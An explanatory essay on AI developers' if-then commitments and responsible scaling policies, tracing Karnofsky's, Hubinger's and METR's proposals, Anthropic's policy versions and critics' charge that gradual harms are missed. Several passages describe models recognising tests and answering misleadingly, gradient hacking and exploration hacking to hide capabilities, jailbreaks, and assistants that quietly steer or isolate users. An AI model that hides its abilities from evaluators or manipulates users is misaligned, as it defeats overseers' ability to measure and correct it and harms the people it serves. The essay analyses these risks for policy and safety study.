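# The case for if-then commitments in AI safety, and the objection that they miss gradual harms

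## What an if-then commitment is and who proposed it

An if-then commitment is a rule for dealing with dangerous AI capabilities before they cause harm. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer must delay releasing the model or building it further until they are. A company can adopt the rule voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large AI developers have published policies of this kind since 2023.

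If-then commitments mostly concern sudden catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. Critics object that they miss diffuse harm, which builds up across many small effects, users or systems without a single catastrophic event. Holden Karnofsky, a leading advocate of the commitments, agrees that they suit such risks poorly.

Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. A full commitment has five parts:

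- a threat model, which is a described path by which a model's capability could lead to serious harm
- a capability threshold, the stated level of ability that triggers the protections (Karnofsky calls it a tripwire)
- an evaluation, the test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close
- the protections themselves, such as filters against misuse and security against theft
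- a condition for halting release, development or both if the protections are not ready.

The test is normally a capability evaluation, of whether a model could do a task if it tried. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes this from a safety evaluation, of when a model would try. A model trained to refuse every dangerous request may still have dangerous knowledge, which a clever user or someone who steals the model may be able to extract. Testers therefore try to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

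### The novice and the expert adviser

Karnofsky works through one commitment in detail, which concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to it.

The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky describes an actor who likely has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise or experience in the field. He counts more than 10 percent, for example, as a substantial chance. He doesn't specify how much damage is catastrophic, but he cites the toll of Covid-19 and earlier pandemics for scale.

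If a model has this ability, the developer must guard against both misuse and theft. It may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both protections are needed because users can often "jailbreak" a model (get past its refusals with certain patterns of dialogue), and anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. A developer that cannot provide both should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky writes that in practice this likely means pausing further development once there are warning signs.

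Publishing the weights of such a model would remove the second protection. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding publication once a model passes the tripwire, but he leaves the question open because freely available models also bring large benefits.

To learn whether a model is near the tripwire, a developer would ideally give novices the model and basic equipment, have them try to build a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes, from the most realistic to the cheapest. Volunteers could attempt comparable laboratory tasks with harmless materials. A human expert could play the part of a future model, which would show where advice helps most. The cheapest substitutes are question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology, which were the most common kind of test when he wrote.

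The cheap tests are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser. Doing well on them doesn't show that a model would make a good one, because the model might only be good at exams.

This is one reason for a safety buffer. The developer adds the protections when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. The buffer also allows for tests that underestimate the model, which may perform better with different prompts, further training or extra tools.

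### From METR's proposal to the Seoul summit

The general scheme came from METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer specify the level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and the point at which it would be too dangerous to continue. METR credited many of the ideas to the researcher Paul Christiano, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

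METR asked for five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. "Limits" corresponds to the capability threshold and "response" to the halting condition. METR added accountability, which covers how outsiders can check that a developer is keeping its commitments. It presented voluntary commitments as a first step companies could take before regulation, and did not expect them to contain the risks adequately.

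The proposal also included an exception, the kind Karnofsky calls an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer might continue past its own limits if less careful rivals were pressing ahead and every other way of stopping them had failed. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe.

METR published the proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after the first company policy built on it, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), took effect. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. For a while people used "RSP" for any such document, but OpenAI called the policy it published that December a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind called its own a Frontier Safety Framework, so METR now uses the neutral term "frontier AI safety policy".

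In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that each company would publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. In the extreme case, the signatories promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to define the thresholds before another summit in France in early 2025.

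Most of the original sixteen companies published something. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes frameworks from ten of them. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework when METR compiled the index. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to version 2.2

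Anthropic organized its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Version 1.0 covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023).

ASL-1 was for systems that plainly posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to be useful to an attacker in practice. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic set the replication threshold at passing half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A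 model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts.

Anthropic measured its safety buffer in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods. It promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the level at which it would become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided triggering one test, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic also promised to pause training if a model triggered a test before the security measures for the next level were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

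Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined in the policy. It offered some early guesses about ASL-4 and promised to define that level's capabilities and warning signs before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had done this on purpose, hoping to work out the upper levels once it better understood more capable models.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, separated two things that the first version had combined. Capability thresholds now described what a model could do, and AI Safety Levels (ASLs) described only safeguards. Anthropic dropped the prespecified tests and the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation could not support such an exact figure. Instead, the company had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. If it could not, it had to act as though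 the model had crossed them. This default puts the burden of proof on the developer when the tests are inconclusive.

By May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 for both deployment and security |
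| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons program of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected, details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |

Two of the four rows lead to ASL-4, which Anthropic still had not fully specified. In March 2025 it had also withdrawn its general promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, arguing that thresholds do not naturally come in groups. Two months later it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time.

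Version 2.2 set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The company could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses. If those measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training on any model of comparable or greater ability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Training could then resume even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished, because customers cannot use a model that is still in training.

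Anthropic kept an escape clause throughout, but the conditions for using it became easier to meet. In version 1.0, the company foresaw loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a global catastrophe. Under version 2.2, it could lower the required safeguards if any other leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

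### What the published policies have in common

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorts their contents into nine elements and counts how many policies include each.

| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
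| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full capability in tests | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

The elements that every company includes are the least demanding ones. Some policies omit the thresholds (the "if") or the halting conditions. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Cohere has neither thresholds nor halting conditions, so its framework is hardly an if-then commitment.

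This count doesn't show how firm each company's promise is. For example, METR includes xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, although xAI describes them as thresholds it "may utilize". METR's report describes the policies without vouching for them, and METR notes in its index that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance.

The figures also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, because METR worked from version 2.2. The latest edition METR lists is dated 9 December 2025.

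### The proponents and their interests

The best-known advocates of these commitments have ties to the company that adopted them first. Hubinger discloses at the start of his post that he is a research scientist at Anthropic and helped draft its RSP. He previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with the danger of human extinction from AI. He describes the central idea as "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that whether a developer may go on to build more capable models depends on test results.

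Karnofsky co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and was then a visiting scholar at Carnegie (Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*). In the Carnegie primer, he discloses that he had worked with METR to define responsible scaling policies and argue for them in public. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has declared a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its responsible scaling policy, so he was not yet an employee when he wrote the primer, though he already had a stake in the subject.

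METR has ties to Anthropic too. It advised the company on its first policy and later reviewed some of its risk reports. Karnofsky later led the work on version 3 of the RSP, and he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

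## Why proponents prefer measurable capability triggers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By October, many people who feared an AI catastrophe were campaigning for a pause of some kind. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger welcomed the campaign but thought it had no coherent policy behind it. He argued that policies with measurable triggers were a better way to get a pause.

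### Why ability is easier to test than intention

Hubinger's case rests on the claim that testers can reliably measure what a model is able to do, but can't yet measure what it would choose to do. He gave his reasons three months earlier in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023).

In the simplest kind of test, evaluators ask a model questions and score its answers. A model that recognizes the test can hide a problem by giving misleading answers. Hubinger expects advanced models to be better at recognizing tests than people are at disguising them, so he would not base regulation on such tests.

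Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, makes it harder for a model to hide a capability. To find out whether a model can learn what it takes to develop biological weapons, for example, testers can write a set of multiple-choice questions, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The training penalizes deliberate wrong answers and should remove the habit. To keep giving them, the model would have to "gradient hack", which means thinking in ways that control how training changes it. Hubinger considers this so difficult that testers can probably trust the method until models are well beyond human ability. He makes an exception for models that can edit their own weights or record commitments to themselves in a database.

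The method needs example answers. For tasks where nobody can write them, testers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds. But if the model avoids ever succeeding, there is nothing to reward, a problem called exploration hacking. Human demonstrations can start the process, as long as humans can do at least an easier version of the task.

Fine-tuning doesn't help testers assess a model's intentions, because once they have trained a model to do something, they can't tell from its behavior whether it would have done so by default. Hubinger hoped for "understanding-based" evaluations, in which testers would examine a model's internal workings closely enough to rule out deception. But in 2023 nobody knew how to measure whether a developer understood its model that well.

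Others have since questioned the capability testing that Hubinger thought reliable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that the tests of the time were extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to draw out a model's full ability. This is consistent with what Hubinger told a critic in 2023, that capability testing was mostly solved in theory and needed good implementation. A later objection concerns the theory itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes failures more boring than gradient hacking. Fine-tuning may need more examples than testers have, and a model may do a task best by some inhuman strategy that human demonstrations don't bring out.

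### From company promises to a final gate

Hubinger sketched how company policies could lead to adequate regulation:

1. AI companies promise to stop scaling up their models at certain capability levels, and to resume only when they meet set targets for safety and security.
2. While models are fairly weak, capability evaluations do almost all the work, by showing that a model couldn't take over even if it tried.
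3. The companies state openly that they don't know what would show a more capable model to be safe.
4. Governments use the companies' policies as the basis for binding rules.
5. Researchers solve the problem of understanding-based evaluation, and governments require developers to pass such a test before scaling any model that might be capable of takeover.
6. Developers either learn to understand their models well enough to pass, or they are stuck and must move resources from scaling into interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

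He called this one possible path to success and did not expect it to happen by default. The fifth step depends on a scientific advance arriving in time. He wanted the policies to include capability tests that used fine-tuning, evidence that nobody was manipulating the results (such as from an external auditor), and an explicit placeholder for the missing safety tests.

Hubinger used the same scheme to answer pause advocates. A pause has to end at some point, so anyone who asks for one presumably has a condition for ending it in mind. He advised them to campaign for putting that condition into RSPs. He sympathized with people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic for the time being. Even for a permanent stop, he thought the best route was an RSP with conditions that were practically impossible to meet.

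One reader of the post defended the letter calling for a six-month pause. Hubinger asked how much longer than six months the pause should last and what would end it. The reader agreed that the conditions for ending it might look much like an RSP, but wanted a moratorium until there were RSPs that countries could accept.

Hubinger and the reader differed mainly over what developers should do before such conditions exist. Hubinger was willing to let them continue because he would have been very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of extinction. The reader shared that intuition but didn't trust it enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power, and a 1 percent risk of everyone dying equals 80 million expected deaths.

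### Why companies and governments might agree

Much of Hubinger's argument is about what people with power would accept. A company or a government can act on a request to "enact an RSP", but he thought neither knew how to respond to a general call for a pause. An RSP is also visibly linked to risk, since its restrictions begin only when a model has a capability that could lead to harm.

The strictest conditions apply to future models, so a company that signs up keeps its current profits and gives up ones it might make later. Hubinger expected this to make commitments easier to get. It also makes a commitment weaker evidence of what the company will do once keeping it means losing money.

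The policy places little burden on developers whose models stay below the threshold. If large language models never become dangerous, it never restricts them, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to object. Advocates of open models can keep publishing weights up to some level of capability. Hubinger would set that level lower than for closed models because open models are easier to misuse.

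He also wanted early successes, because he hoped that modest first policies, with their gaps acknowledged, would build support for stronger ones. He quoted an argument from political science that US presidents gain influence by getting legislation passed. He thought that if 80 percent of companies had accepted a safety standard and the rest were moving ahead without it, governments would see the obvious solution. A critic answered that the obvious response might not solve the problem.

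Hubinger's boldest claim is that the choice of capabilities to test hardly matters, at least where the danger is human extinction. He thought most dangerous capabilities were highly correlated, so a model good at one would be good at the others. Testers could therefore focus on whichever capabilities policymakers found most striking. He proposed checking the correlation directly and changing course if it was weak, but he offered no measurements in the post.

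Correlation alone would not be enough, because two abilities can improve together while one becomes dangerous a model generation before the other. Testing the slower one would then reveal the danger too late. Hubinger acknowledged in the discussion below his post that correlated capabilities could also all become dangerous at once. He proposed continuing to test during training and limiting how far a developer could scale beyond the last model it had shown to be safe.

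### Agreeing on a condition without agreeing on a date

Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments overlaps with Hubinger's but relies less on a particular route to regulation. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that such a commitment could suit both people who expect dangerous capabilities very soon and people who expect them in the distant future or never. The first group would expect it to bring in protections soon, while the second would expect it to require little more than the tests. METR made the same argument in 2023, provided that the evaluations were accurate enough.

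A stated threshold also gives evaluation designers a target. Developers can try different methods and learn which are practical before a regulator has to choose.

Third, a company that expects to reach a threshold in a certain number of years can plan how much security and how many staff it will need by then. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Karnofsky hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to develop strong protections because they could not release powerful models without them.

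Some of this work would be useful even if companies had focused on the wrong threats. Many threat models call for the same protections, especially security for model weights, so preparing for one danger can also help against unforeseen ones.

### Five criteria for a threshold

The first company policies listed thresholds without explaining how the companies had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria:

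- **A plausible threat model.** If developers released the model widely without special protections, it would add to the risks that society already faces.
- **Protections that are hard to provide.** If a cheap and quick measure would deal with the risk, developers should simply take it as soon as the risk looks plausible.
- **Very high potential damage.** Without the protections, there is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
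- **A description that testers can use.** It should be specific enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest test that developers could in principle run and base decisions on.
- **A capability that might arrive fairly soon.** Karnofsky mostly considers things that some human experts can already do, and that a remote worker could do through a computer.

Many candidates fail the damage criterion because Karnofsky counts only the damage that would remain after society had reacted. If a model were very good at fraud, for example, banks might respond to early cases by spending more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and so limit the total loss.

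He selected six thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, including the novice-adviser case, and two concern cyberattacks. The other two cover persuasion and the automation of AI research. The evidence for them is uneven. For pandemics, he cited trillions of dollars in losses from Covid-19. For cyberattacks, he cited the 2017 NotPetya malware, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and he thought the case for those thresholds was probably weaker. He described the list as a sketch meant to provoke further analysis.

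### How a limit evaluation anchors cheaper tests

Company thresholds have used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which testers could interpret differently. To address this, Karnofsky proposes describing the limit evaluation alongside the threshold. For the novice adviser, the model would have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon. For discovering software vulnerabilities, professional researchers would get early access to the model, and testers would see whether the researchers found flaws much faster.

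He cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent for testing state weapons programs. In it, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

Such tests are slow and expensive, but testers don't have to run them on every model. They can look for a task that is cheaper to test and that a model would have to master before it could pass the limit evaluation. A model that fails this task probably lacks the dangerous capability, and one that succeeds moves on to a harder test. This reasoning works only if the task really is a prerequisite and the testers have drawn out the model's best performance.

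A model that passes the limit evaluation might still not be dangerous in the real world. But no harder practical test would be left to show whether it is, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has crossed the threshold, and act accordingly.

### Weighing damage against delay

The damage thresholds rest on the principle that protections are worth having if they reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Karnofsky calls this a high bar. He gives no numerical example, so the figures below are invented.

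Suppose a model has crossed a threshold. Releasing it without protections would bring a 2 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe and a 20 percent chance of a $15 billion one. Protections would prevent 80 percent of the expected damage. They would cost $1 billion to build and delay release by six months, at a loss of $1 billion a month in benefits to users and the company. Only the chance of the larger catastrophe is different in the right-hand column.

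| Invented example | 2% chance of the larger catastrophe | 0.5% chance of the larger catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage without protections | $13 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Damage averted | $10.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Cost of protections and delay | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Net result | $3.4 billion gain | $2.6 billion loss |

The answer depends on whether a rare event has a 2 percent or a 0.5 percent chance of happening, which no capability test can measure. Karnofsky accepts that judgments about likelihood will always play a large part.

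The example also shows why he and Hubinger prefer a condition to an immediate pause. Suppose the next model has only a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold. Imposing the protections and the delay regardless would cost $7 billion and avert about $1 billion of expected damage in the left-hand case. With a reliable test, the developer pays the $7 billion only if the model crosses, so the expected cost is $0.7 billion for the same benefit. Someone who thinks the next model might kill everyone, or that the test might miss the danger, would use different numbers and could reasonably prefer the pause.

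### The objections of 2023

Many of the people who objected in October 2023 feared AI at least as much as Hubinger did. Some complained that advocates described an ideal RSP while companies published much vaguer ones. An ideal policy would name its tests, the scores that would stop development and the safeguards that would follow. Anthropic's first policy left most of these undecided for the most dangerous models. Critics feared that policymakers would hear about the ideal policy and believe companies had already adopted it.

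*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) criticized Anthropic for calling some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. Established risk management first decides how much risk is acceptable, then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong. According to the post, the RSPs did neither. It also objected to the escape clause because every company believes it is one of the responsible ones.

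Hubinger replied that he already agreed the existing policies were insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was whether adopting them would make better regulation easier or harder to get later. He expected it to become easier, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving governments new chances to act. The post's author expected dangerous models to arrive before governments could revise their rules. Hubinger's reply does little to address the possibility that policymakers might think the first policies are adequate.

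METR responded to that problem by revising its text on 26 October. It removed the phrase "a pragmatic middle ground", which the original ARC Evals version had used to place RSPs between wanting a moratorium and thinking it too early to worry. The original had also said that adopting an RSP should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer would recognize danger and react, and METR added "ideally" to that claim. It also stated near the top that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

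In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano estimated that very good responsible scaling policies, effectively implemented, might cut risk tenfold. He added that a great deal of risk would remain, that a lasting and enforced global pause would reduce it further, and that "responsible scaling" might be the wrong name.

Other critics worried that if only concrete proposals count, people will measure what is easy to measure and come to believe they understand more than they do. One compared this with neuroscience, where researchers have run many experiments on reaction times and brain signals but still can't say what attention is.

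Hubinger answered that his proposal asked for concrete tests only of capabilities, where he thought they already worked, and left open how to test safety. He argued that any test of understanding written in 2023 would have been too easy to game. This is a good answer to the charge that he was presenting weak safety tests as strong ones, but it is less convincing about dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because there he relied on understanding-based evaluations that did not yet exist. One critic suggested making a test of understanding a binding requirement immediately and letting named outside researchers decide later whether a proposed test is good enough.

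The angriest objection was about honesty. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture and a co-author who signs as Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress toward human-level AI should stop, but publicly promoted RSPs because a stop seemed infeasible. They called this lying and said it did practical damage, because people kept telling the two of them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a stop.

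A commenter replied that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20.

Karnofsky met that standard the same month by stating his preference. He thought the world was not ready for the AI it might soon build, and put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if such systems came soon. If everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, that also covered advances in algorithms and the production of specialized chips. He doubted the value of a partial pause, because large training runs might stop while chips and algorithms kept improving, and progress could then be extremely fast once the ban ended. He thought a US moratorium would probably be good if it had broad public support, but bad if it rested on executive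 orders the next president might cancel.

This answers the charge of concealment against Karnofsky, and Christiano's post answers it for Christiano. Hubinger also told his readers that he favored a pause and thought RSPs were the best way to get one. Promoting the compromise may still have made a full pause less likely. Critics argued that it did, since a policy seems unrealistic partly because influential people keep calling it that. They also pointed out that the compromise was only with people less worried than Karnofsky. He confirmed this, and said that compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress.

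## The charge that gradual harms are left out, and the replies

Hubinger's critics in 2023 mostly agreed with him about which dangers mattered but disagreed about how to prevent them. Other critics object to the choice of dangers, arguing that AI could do great damage through many small effects, none of which would cross a capability threshold.

### Catastrophe without a catastrophic event

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse. In the "decisive" case, one extremely advanced system causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" case, smaller disruptions weaken markets, institutions and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse.

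Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with an imagined future around 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have destroyed trust in public information, and criminals control huge networks of hacked household devices. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too divided to organize a recovery. An if-then commitment on cyberattacks might prevent the blackout, but it would not address the weaknesses that allowed the blackout to cause a collapse.

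In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without a final shock. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work. Pay for labor makes up about 60 percent of US GDP, and a government funded by taxes needs productive citizens. If AI can do the work better, companies and states that keep humans in charge will fall behind those that don't. People then lose income, and with it their bargaining power.

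Attempts to fix one part of this problem can make another part worse. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying against rules that would protect human workers. All of this could happen without a sudden jump in capability or an AI with hostile goals, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

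Both accounts are arguments about possible futures, and the evidence for them is indirect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the two scenarios and points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, since a society with failing institutions might struggle to keep building data centers.

But the charge doesn't depend on such extreme outcomes. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who reads only one will find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make other views harder to consider. Li and colleagues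 offer this as an illustration and don't assume that repeated use is harmful. They also cite research in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions.

### Why a capability threshold misses these harms

A capability evaluation tests whether one model can do one dangerous task. Diffuse harm depends on how many people use a model, what they use it for, and which other systems are in use. A model could be harmless with a thousand users and damaging with a billion, with the same test scores.

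Suppose 400 million people use AI assistants that steer them toward slightly overpriced products, and each person loses $50 a year. The losses total $20 billion a year, twice Karnofsky's lower damage threshold of $10 billion. But his thresholds apply to a catastrophe, and no single loss here exceeds $50. If five companies have equal shares of the users, each company's product accounts for $4 billion a year. A company that assessed only its own product would find less than $10 billion in damage, even if it added up all the losses for the year.

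The assistants in this example don't need any unusual ability. Models could already recommend an overpriced product years ago, so no test would show a new capability when the losses became large. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because almost every model would then meet it.

Hubinger's post does not address diffuse harm. His claim that dangerous capabilities are correlated doesn't apply to it, because it is about abilities that improve together as models improve. In the example, the losses grow with the number of users while the models' abilities stay the same.

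### What the policies and laws cover

In its December 2025 comparison, METR listed the threat models in each of the twelve published policies. Counting them gives the following totals.

| Threat model | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or advanced autonomy | 5 |
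| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 (Google DeepMind, NVIDIA) |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (Cohere, NVIDIA) |

Job loss, loss of skills and emotional dependence don't appear at all. By METR's count, Cohere and NVIDIA are also among the three companies whose policies had no capability thresholds, so neither connects discrimination to a trigger. Google DeepMind does have a threshold for harmful manipulation. But METR describes the persuasion threat in these policies as malicious actors running large campaigns, for example to interfere in an election, which is closer to an attack than to a slow change in what people believe.

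OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves more room for gradual harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that it covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition doesn't require a single event, and the hypothetical losses from overpriced purchases would reach $200 billion in ten years. But under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if testers can measure capabilities that closely correlate with the harm, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The overpriced purchases would meet neither condition. Gradual disempowerment might count as impossible to remedy, but it still has no capability test.

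California's law is stricter about excluding gradual harms. Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, as METR notes. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". The dollar figure is a tenth of Karnofsky's lower one, but the single-incident requirement excludes cumulative harm of any size.

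In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. They may supplement these with other measures, such as estimates of risk, which could take account of how widely people use a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that company policies and the EU code partly cover "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on AI, while Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover them.

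The audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would leave out the gradual loss of skills and the transformation of the economy. The paper checks its list of risks against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covers every entry that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is weak evidence about diffuse harm, because a harm with no incident never enters the database.

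Researchers have also paid little attention to some of these harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Only 10 concerned threats to cognition or mental health, and none concerned deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practicing because they rely on AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that none of 2,182 AI safety papers names Black communities, and that work on cumulative harms to them in health care and hiring mostly appears as ethics research. But only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 percent, deal with catastrophic risk, so although catastrophes dominate the company policies, they have not displaced other subjects in research.

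### Noticing and reacting

Karnofsky concedes much of the charge. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he writes that if-then commitments suit risks where prevention is feasible and important. He suggests that risks that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to prepare for, and that the best approach to them may be "noticing and reacting to risky dynamics".

His example of bank fraud shows how well this can work, because banks see the losses in their own accounts and have a reason to stop them. But each user in the invented example loses about a dollar a week and probably never finds out, while the sellers profit.

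One of the companies could still detect the loss by giving a random group of users an assistant without the bias and comparing their spending with that of a second group who kept the biased one. Suppose annual spending on these products has a standard deviation of $2,000. By a standard calculation, the company would need about 25,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50 difference. That is a small experiment for a company with 80 million users, but very hard for an outsider to run. The obstacle is that nobody has to run the experiment or act on the result.

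Other harms are harder to trace. Li and colleagues point out that if a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the isolation may have led the person to use it. They also cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with greater well-being for some, lower well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest. An average across all of them could hide the group with lower well-being.

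Waiting for clear evidence also requires that people can still act once they have it. A company can refund customers who overpaid, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment would weaken people's means of resisting it, such as strikes, votes and protests. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes. If they are right, waiting for clear evidence is a bad plan for this risk, though it may be reasonable for fraud.

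Better monitoring might give people more time to respond. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to track by arguing that the complexity is a reason to monitor them closely. This explains why monitoring would be valuable but doesn't show that it would work, and Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need better ways to identify critical points.

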